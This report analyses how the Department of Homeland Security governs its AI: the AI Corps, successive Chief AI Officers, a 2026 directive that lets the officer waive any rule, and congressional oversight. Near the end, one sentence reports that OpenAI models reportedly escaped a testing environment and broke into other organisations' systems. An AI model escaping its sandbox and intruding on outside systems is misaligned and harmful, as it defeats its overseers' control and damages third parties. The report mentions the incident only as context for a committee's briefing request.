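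Michael Boyce became the first director of the AI Corps. He had interviewed refugees for the government and later worked at OMB, where he helped write the part of Biden's AI order on federal use of generative AI. DHS announced the first ten hires on 25 June 2024. They included a former Google manager who had led YouTube's work against election misinformation, the chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory, and the founder of several health care start-ups. The Corps's planned work ranged from fentanyl trafficking to immigration services, so it was mainly a team for building and improving tools, although several members had experience in safety or responsible use.

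Its best-known product was DHSChat, an internal chatbot that the department launched in December 2024. Employees could use it with non-public information to draft reports and summarise documents, which they could not safely do with a commercial chatbot. Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* put its audience at about 19,000 staff, in a department of some 260,000.

At its height the Corps had 50 positions and was said to be the largest dedicated AI team in the federal government. In April 2025, after the change of president, Federal News Network reported that DHS was looking to cut the Corps, and Boyce left that month. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* said in March 2026 that reports suggested the team had disbanded and its remaining members had moved to other jobs. DHS did not answer questions about it.

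The department has therefore not confirmed that the Corps is gone, but a second piece of evidence suggests that it is. Chris Kraft, who helped lead the Corps and is now CIO and Chief AI Officer of the Secret Service, described his new AI group as "similar to what we had" at headquarters, and he would hardly use the past tense about a team that was still operating. The Corps almost certainly no longer exists as a working unit, though some of its members may still be at DHS. The department also lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months, so it probably could not have replaced the Corps' skills from its existing staff.

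Kraft's group at the Secret Service, a DHS component, will start with ten people. He argues that specialists inside a component understand its work better than a team visiting from headquarters. He also told Nextgov/FCW (*Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*) that he saw value in having experts as federal employees instead of contractors. Both points are sensible, but ten people at one component cannot help ICE or CBP, which have many more AI uses, test a vendor's system.

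### Who has been Chief AI Officer since Hysen

Hysen left in January 2025. David Larrimore, the chief technology officer since 2021, took over as Chief AI Officer, which briefly separated that post from the CIO's. He had a team of about 150 employees and contractors and stayed until 25 April.

By then the department had a new CIO, Antoine McCord, a former Marine who came from the defence technology company Anduril in March 2025. The department's AI compliance plan, due that September, also listed him as Chief AI Officer, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. AI.gov no longer listed agencies' Chief AI Officers. At various times McCord was also acting chief information security officer and head of the Office of Biometric Identity Management, which runs the department's central system for matching fingerprints and faces. He therefore had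 a larger conflict of interest than Hysen had in his two jobs, since he might have to judge the risks of a biometric system he also managed.

McCord's ties to Anduril, his former employer, added to the problem. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril* that DHS spent about $148 million on the company's services in fiscal 2025 and $431 million in fiscal 2026. McCord returned to Anduril after leaving DHS in August 2026. The spending does not show that he influenced any contract, but it is a good reason for someone else to decide whether Anduril's products need safeguards.

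McCord did tighten control in one area, the use of commercial generative AI. In 2025 he told components to restrict tools such as ChatGPT and directed staff to internal ones, including DHSChat (CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025)). He also withdrew the earlier guidance on commercial tools as outdated. This removed much of the basis for the Inspector General's complaint about weak vetting, because it ended most of the use that needed vetting.

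In September 2025 DHS published the new AI strategy that OMB memo M-25-21 required. The fullest public description, Kiteworks' *DHS AI Strategy Unveiled*, comes from a company that sells a product of the kind the strategy calls for, so its enthusiasm deserves some caution. It describes plans for:

- a central gateway through which every component would reach approved AI services
- common standards for data, including records of where each dataset came from
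- a requirement to tie AI spending to measurable results

DHS also planned to monitor and reauthorise systems continuously instead of at fixed intervals. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025) independently mentions the gateway and the continuous authorisation. Records of data sources would address a failing GAO had found at CISA. The gateway could also help headquarters discover AI uses that components had not reported, but only if those tools ran through it, and vendor-hosted systems might not.

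Kyle Schutt became acting CIO on 31 August 2026 and also took over the biometric office. He is a software engineer who had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. Neither Jamison (2026), in *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer*, nor FedScoop's report of his appointment said who would be Chief AI Officer. Schutt may well hold that title too, as McCord did. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots*, cited ProPublica's reporting that he was partly responsible for closing the department's civil rights office. That office had been one of the three headquarters reviewers in 2024, and the Inspector General had wanted DHS to strengthen it.

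### The power to waive any rule

A revised version of Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it in October without an announcement. Wilkinson found it mostly in line with the 2025 version. The ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on improper predictions of emotional state or future behaviour remains, with minimal changes. DHS removed or edited language on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure that it "complies" with them. This change makes it harder for the officer to object to a lawful system that leaves people with less privacy in practice, which the old wording arguably allowed.

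Under a new provision, components must share custom-built code and models across the government and release AI code publicly. Tom Bowman of CDT welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that a component might reuse a model for a purpose nobody had reviewed for its effects on privacy or civil rights.

The most contested change lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. OMB's memos under both Biden and Trump allow only much narrower waivers. The last two entries in the right-hand column follow Bowman's reading of the directive.

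| | Waiver under OMB's memos | Waiver under the 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer can waive | One or more minimum practices for a particular use | Any requirement, including a prohibition |
| Condition | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Consistency with law, regulation and government-wide policy |
| Duration | The officer must recertify it every year | No expiry date |
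| Disclosure | Report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary | No notice to Congress or the public |

Bowman also objected that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office has to review a waiver independently. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, acknowledged that waivers must be consistent with law and policy, but thought any competent Chief AI Officer could write a justification that met this condition.

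That condition keeps some protections in place. OMB's memo is government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use the directive to exempt a high-impact tool from testing or an impact assessment. To do that, he would still have to meet OMB's stricter test and report the waiver. He also cannot authorise anything unlawful. The new power therefore applies mainly to rules that DHS imposed on itself, such as the bans on relying solely on AI and on surveillance that is lawful but improper. OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI but has no equivalent ban on relying solely on it, so waiving the DHS ban could matter to someone facing arrest or the loss of benefits.

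DHS could have dropped those bans altogether, since a department can rewrite its own directives. Outsiders can compare a rewritten directive with the old one, as Wilkinson did, but they may find no record of a waiver. The secrecy is a bigger problem than the power to waive the bans, and DHS could fix much of it by publishing each waiver and making it expire after a year.

An ICE contract may soon test the directive. In September 2026 the agency awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let ICE monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. ICE said its CIO's office would assess whether any AI the company uses complies with the directive. The office might find that the monitoring is proper, or that AI plays little part in it. If it finds a violation, the Chief AI Officer could waive the directive's ban.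 The public might never learn which of these happened.

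## What the House Homeland Security Committee has examined

Congress can ask for records that DHS does not publish, such as a waiver or an impact assessment. In mid-2024, the House Homeland Security Committee had two good opportunities to examine DHS's own use of AI. It held a hearing on AI in homeland security in May and heard sworn testimony from Eric Hysen, then DHS's Chief AI Officer, in June. Members spent most of both hearings on other subjects. In 2026, the committee's Democrats demanded far more information about DHS surveillance, but as the minority they could not compel answers.

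### The May 2024 hearing on AI

The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee had already held a hearing in December 2023 on how DHS and CISA could help to secure AI. The full committee followed it on 22 May 2024 with a hearing on how DHS could adopt the technology. Four witnesses appeared, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025):

- Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics, which builds robots that inspect infrastructure
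- Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company
- Ajay Amlani of iProov, which sells biometric identity checks
- Jake Laperruque of CDT, whom the Democrats had invited

None of the witnesses worked for DHS, so members had nobody to ask whether the inventory was accurate. When Michael Guest, a Mississippi Republican, asked how DHS could use AI to identify people crossing the southern border, Amlani said he could not speak for the department and talked instead about his time there in 2003.

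Laperruque told Guest that face recognition is much more reliable with a well-lit, close-up photo taken while officers process someone than with one taken at a distance or at night. A year later, ICE and CBP officers began using the face recognition phone app Mobile Fortify in the field, where they have much less control over lighting and distance.

Mark Green, the Republican chairman, opened by saying the committee had "an oversight obligation to make sure we harness AI technologies right". He named several of the department's uses of AI, including CBP's border cameras and ICE's analysis of large datasets, and said face recognition at airports needed strong privacy protections. But he wanted Congress to consider how regulation would affect American businesses, and he warned at length about competition from China.

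Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat, said the government should test its AI repeatedly for bias, and that law enforcement agencies needed "an exacting review" of risks to people's rights. He then said he was confident that DHS would protect those rights, although GAO had reported only five months earlier that the department's inventory lacked required information. He probably trusted the department partly because his own party ran it, and he no longer trusted it after the administration changed.

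Most of the questions that followed were about AI used outside the department. Members asked about hackers, faked videos in elections, the shortage of cybersecurity workers and the use of actors' voices without permission. Green conceded that five-minute rounds of questions "just aren't getting it" and suggested a longer, informal session.

A few exchanges concerned the government's own systems. Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked about civil liberties. Laperruque said that among DHS's tools, software for assessing damage posed little or no risk to people's rights, while face recognition, the analysis of phone data and automated targeting systems posed serious risks. He also pointed out that no federal law or regulation specifically governed law enforcement's use of face recognition.

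Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, also wanted limits. He had introduced the Transparent Automated Governance Act, which would require agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or are subject to its decisions, and to let them appeal to a human. The Trump administration's 2025 OMB memo later dropped a similar duty to notify people. Higgins had worked on AI mainly with colleagues on the House Oversight Committee, and in this hearing he asked how AI could help with border security and criminal investigations.

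Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, made the best argument against disclosure. She worried that requiring agencies to reveal how they use AI to defend networks could give attackers a "roadmap". Sikorski agreed there was a trade-off. He thought close oversight was right for AI that helps decide who gets a home loan, but could slow cyber defence work. Lee's concern is reasonable for the methods CISA uses to detect intruders, and OMB's rules already let agencies withhold such sensitive details. It is much weaker for a tool like Mobile Fortify, which officers hold up to people's faces.

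Laperruque proposed going well beyond the inventory. He wanted Congress to create an independent board inside the executive branch, with security clearances and access to all AI used for national security. Agencies would have to review their impact assessments for declassification and report each year how many people their AI had affected and in how many court cases the government had used evidence derived from it.

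His model was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In 2014 that board found that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no meaningful counterterrorism value, and Congress outlawed it the next year. A similar board for AI could examine the classified and sensitive uses that the inventory leaves out, though it would still depend on the executive branch for access to them.

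### The chairman's question about the inventory

The clearest exchange on the inventory took place in writing after the hearing. Green described the inventory to Laperruque and asked how it could "shape industry AI efforts" and whether it had any gaps that "AI-based solutions" could address. Green apparently saw the inventory as a guide to what DHS might buy next, and a gap as a task the department did not yet have a tool for.

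Laperruque instead addressed the more important question of whether the inventory was complete. He wrote that it was a positive step but had "disturbing gaps and omissions", meaning AI that DHS was using and had not listed. He gave two examples. DHS had listed ICE's face recognition only for Homeland Security Investigations, the agency's criminal investigators, although news reports had shown ICE using it for general immigration enforcement. DHS had also listed CBP's face recognition only for checking travellers entering and leaving the country, and had omitted its use by Border Patrol agents in the field.

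His ICE example relied on a 2019 *Washington Post* article and a 2022 Georgetown University study, so ICE's practice could have changed by 2024. But the Inspector General later found that DHS had failed to report ICE's face recognition system, which suggests he was broadly right.

Laperruque also explained why even a complete inventory would not be enough. DHS had listed an ICE tool called "Mobile Device Analytics", which searches data from phones for evidence and recognises objects such as guns and drugs. CBP was copying data from as many as 10,000 phones a year during border searches and keeping it for 15 years in a database that 2,700 staff could search. Laperruque asked whether ICE was running its tool on CBP's database, and if so, how often and for what purposes. Readers of the inventory could not tell, because it described the tool but not the data officers fed into it.

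That was a good question for a congressional committee, which can ask for details too sensitive to publish. But Laperruque seems to have written his answers in June, so members may not have seen them before Hysen testified that month. The Government Publishing Office printed the answers in 2025, after DHS had released a much fuller inventory.

### Hysen's testimony in June 2024

Hysen testified on 26 June 2024 at a full committee hearing on the shortage of cybersecurity workers. He had testified to a House Oversight subcommittee in September 2023 about how federal agencies use AI, but this committee called him to talk about hiring. Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the committee, presided because Green was absent. The other witnesses came from the Defense Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House cyber office.

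Garbarino introduced Hysen to members as the department's first Chief AI Officer. Hysen was in the middle of a review to determine which DHS tools needed safeguards by December, but the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Finding 500,000* (2025) shows that nobody at the hearing asked him about that review or the inventory.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2024), Hysen said he had "immediately recognized the synergies" between his jobs as Chief Information Officer and Chief AI Officer. No member asked whether the two jobs might also conflict. He also wrote that more than 5,000 employees had taken a training course that allowed them to use commercial generative AI tools at work. Members didn't ask how DHS had checked those tools, a process the Inspector General later criticised as weak.

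The AI Corps received slightly more attention. Hysen told the committee that more than 6,000 people had applied, seven had started work and another 19 were in the process of joining. The Corps would help DHS use AI against fentanyl trafficking and child abuse, and "identify and mitigate safety and security considerations".

Garbarino mentioned that the department had announced the Corps' first ten hires the day before. He then moved straight to a different shortage, saying that CISA had only four employees and five contractors to respond to attacks on industrial control systems. This was a legitimate priority for the chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, but he did not examine the Corps' work.

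Funding came up once, when Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, raised the Republican spending bill due on the House floor that day. He said it would cut the budget of Hysen's office by $2 million from the previous year, leaving it $6 million below the administration's request. Hysen replied that the request included money to build up the department's AI expertise and train its staff. Magaziner suggested that the two parties work together to restore the funds.

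Green later sent Hysen written questions, two of them about the Corps. He asked what skills DHS wanted and how it assessed candidates. DHS said it wanted people who had built or managed AI products or shaped AI policy, and that it tested them with interviews, technical discussions and practical scenarios. Green also asked whether the government could copy the model for cybersecurity. DHS said it could, but that the hiring process took a lot of administrative work and would need better tools and funding to expand.

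Green also asked how AI could help recruitment. DHS warned that AI hiring tools could be biased and said any agency considering them should follow OMB's rules for AI. The committee could have used that standard to check the tool that ICE later used to score résumés.

DHS answered all of Green's questions in time for the printed record, while the Defense Department and NIST had answered none of theirs. So a Democratic administration cooperated with a Republican chairman at least once. But the questions were easy to answer, because Green was asking DHS to describe a programme it was proud of. They did not test whether the department would hand over records that made it look bad.

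### What the Democrats demanded in 2026

On 15 January 2026, Thompson announced a bill to curb what he called DHS's "unchecked" mobile biometric surveillance. Its progress depended on the chairman, Garbarino.

Six weeks later Thompson and 14 other Democrats made a much broader demand. In a letter of 27 February to Kristi Noem, then the secretary, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) accused DHS of using "dragnet surveillance tools" against Americans who opposed the administration. They gave her two weeks to answer ten requests, which included:

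- every DHS policy on collecting, keeping and sharing data, including the use of surveillance technology
- a description of each surveillance or data programme, with its costs and its privacy assessments
- a list of every watchlist or database of people, with the rules for adding someone and the number of citizens in it
- the department's definitions of "domestic terrorist" and "Antifa", and its policies for applying those labels
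- details of how the TSA checks airline passengers' data for immigration enforcement
- the name and level of access of everyone from DOGE who had used DHS systems

Several of the practices they listed involve AI or may involve it. They said ICE had used face recognition on protesters while the technology was still in beta testing. They also cited a 404 Media report on ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people. According to the report, the tool shows potential targets on a map, brings up a file on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. If AI also produces the score, the department's reason for exempting ELITE from the safeguards is incomplete, because rating how far an officer can trust an address goes beyond extracting it.

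The Democrats' main concern was that officers would label critics as domestic terrorists without evidence, use the label to justify surveillance, and then use what they collected to label more people. The letter's strongest example was a video from Portland, Maine, in which an immigration agent photographed the car of a woman who had been recording him. He told her that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The agent may have been bluffing, but requesting a list of databases was a sensible way to find out.

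AI safeguards such as testing and monitoring can reduce false matches, but they would not prevent the tracking of protesters, which a perfectly accurate face recognition system would make easier. The Democrats therefore had a good reason to ask about data and watchlists instead of the AI inventory, which would not show who is on a watchlist.

Still, the Democrats missed an opportunity to ask for Mobile Fortify's impact assessment, its test results and any waiver. DHS would have found it hard to call so short a request unreasonable. By ICE's account, the impact assessment was unfinished, and OMB's deadline was five weeks away. The Democrats asked instead for privacy assessments, which are separate documents, and did not mention the inventory, the Chief AI Officer or OMB's safeguards.

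The breadth of the letter also made it easier to ignore. Almost every DHS office collects or stores data, and no department of that size could describe all of its data programmes in two weeks. Most of the allegations came from news reports because the minority could obtain so little from DHS directly. Noem remained secretary for less than another month before Trump fired her in March.

### Other priorities

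The Democrats' later letters moved further from AI. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Correspondence* page lists 20 items between mid-July and 4 November 2026, including letters on shootings by immigration officers, conditions in detention, electric shock gloves for ICE agents, the purchase of ten luxury jets, and the possible deployment of ICE to polling places. None of the published summaries mentions the AI inventory, the AI Corps or the Chief AI Officer, although DHS revised both its inventory and its main AI directive during those months. The full letters may mention them, but AI governance was not a leading concern, which is understandable given the deaths and alleged threats to voting that members were raising.

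One of the 20 items was about AI. On 3 August Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing after its models reportedly escaped a testing environment and broke into other organisations' systems. As at the May 2024 hearing, the two parties could agree more easily on questions about a company's AI than on questions about ICE's AI.

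On 30 September Thompson and Lou Correa, a California Democrat, asked GAO to review whether DHS has adequate safeguards against wrongly arresting and deporting US citizens. Any review may eventually reveal more about the department's own tools. A false face match could lead to such an arrest or deportation, so auditors would have good reason to examine Mobile Fortify.

### The 2026 elections

On 4 November, the day after the elections, Thompson wrote to Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin. In the letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), he accused DHS of "repeated refusal to cooperate" and renewed every request made since January 2025, including the ten from February. He set a deadline of 2 December for answers and asked for written assurance by 11 November that DHS would not destroy or alter any records.

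Thompson's complaint is one side's account, and it does not identify which requests DHS ignored and which it answered only in part. He also overstated his case by saying the refusals breached the department's legal obligations, since DHS has no general duty to answer a ranking member's letter. His demand that DHS preserve records has a firmer basis because the Federal Records Act already requires it, and he noted that deliberately destroying federal records is punishable by up to three years in prison. Investigators in 2027 will need those records, including any that DHS kept on its AI reviews.

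*Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. A Democrat, most likely Thompson, will then chair the committee. The committee will have to adopt new rules for the new Congress. If it keeps the current ones, the new chair can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without Republican consent. As recently as September, Thompson had to write to Garbarino to request a hearing on threats to the country.

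Subpoenas are the Democrats' strongest tool, but funding and the White House limit what the party can achieve, according to *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?* (Terpstra, 2026). Republicans gave ICE and CBP very large sums in their 2025 budget law, which weakens any threat to withhold money. If an official defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The White House has dismissed the planned inquiries as "sham investigations", and an official reminded Democrats that the administration still controls the federal government.

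The committee will also have to divide its time between AI and other subjects. Gibson (2026) reported in *Dems put Noem on notice* that Democrats are preparing to call Noem back to answer for her time as secretary. Ramirez's list of people to subpoena includes Noem, Mullin, the border czar Tom Homan, the former Border Patrol commander Gregory Bovino and the White House adviser Stephen Miller. All five helped direct immigration enforcement, but none has been the department's Chief AI Officer. The committee could still learn a good deal from them about ICE's AI if members ask who approved Mobile Fortify for use on the street before ICE had finished its impact assessment.
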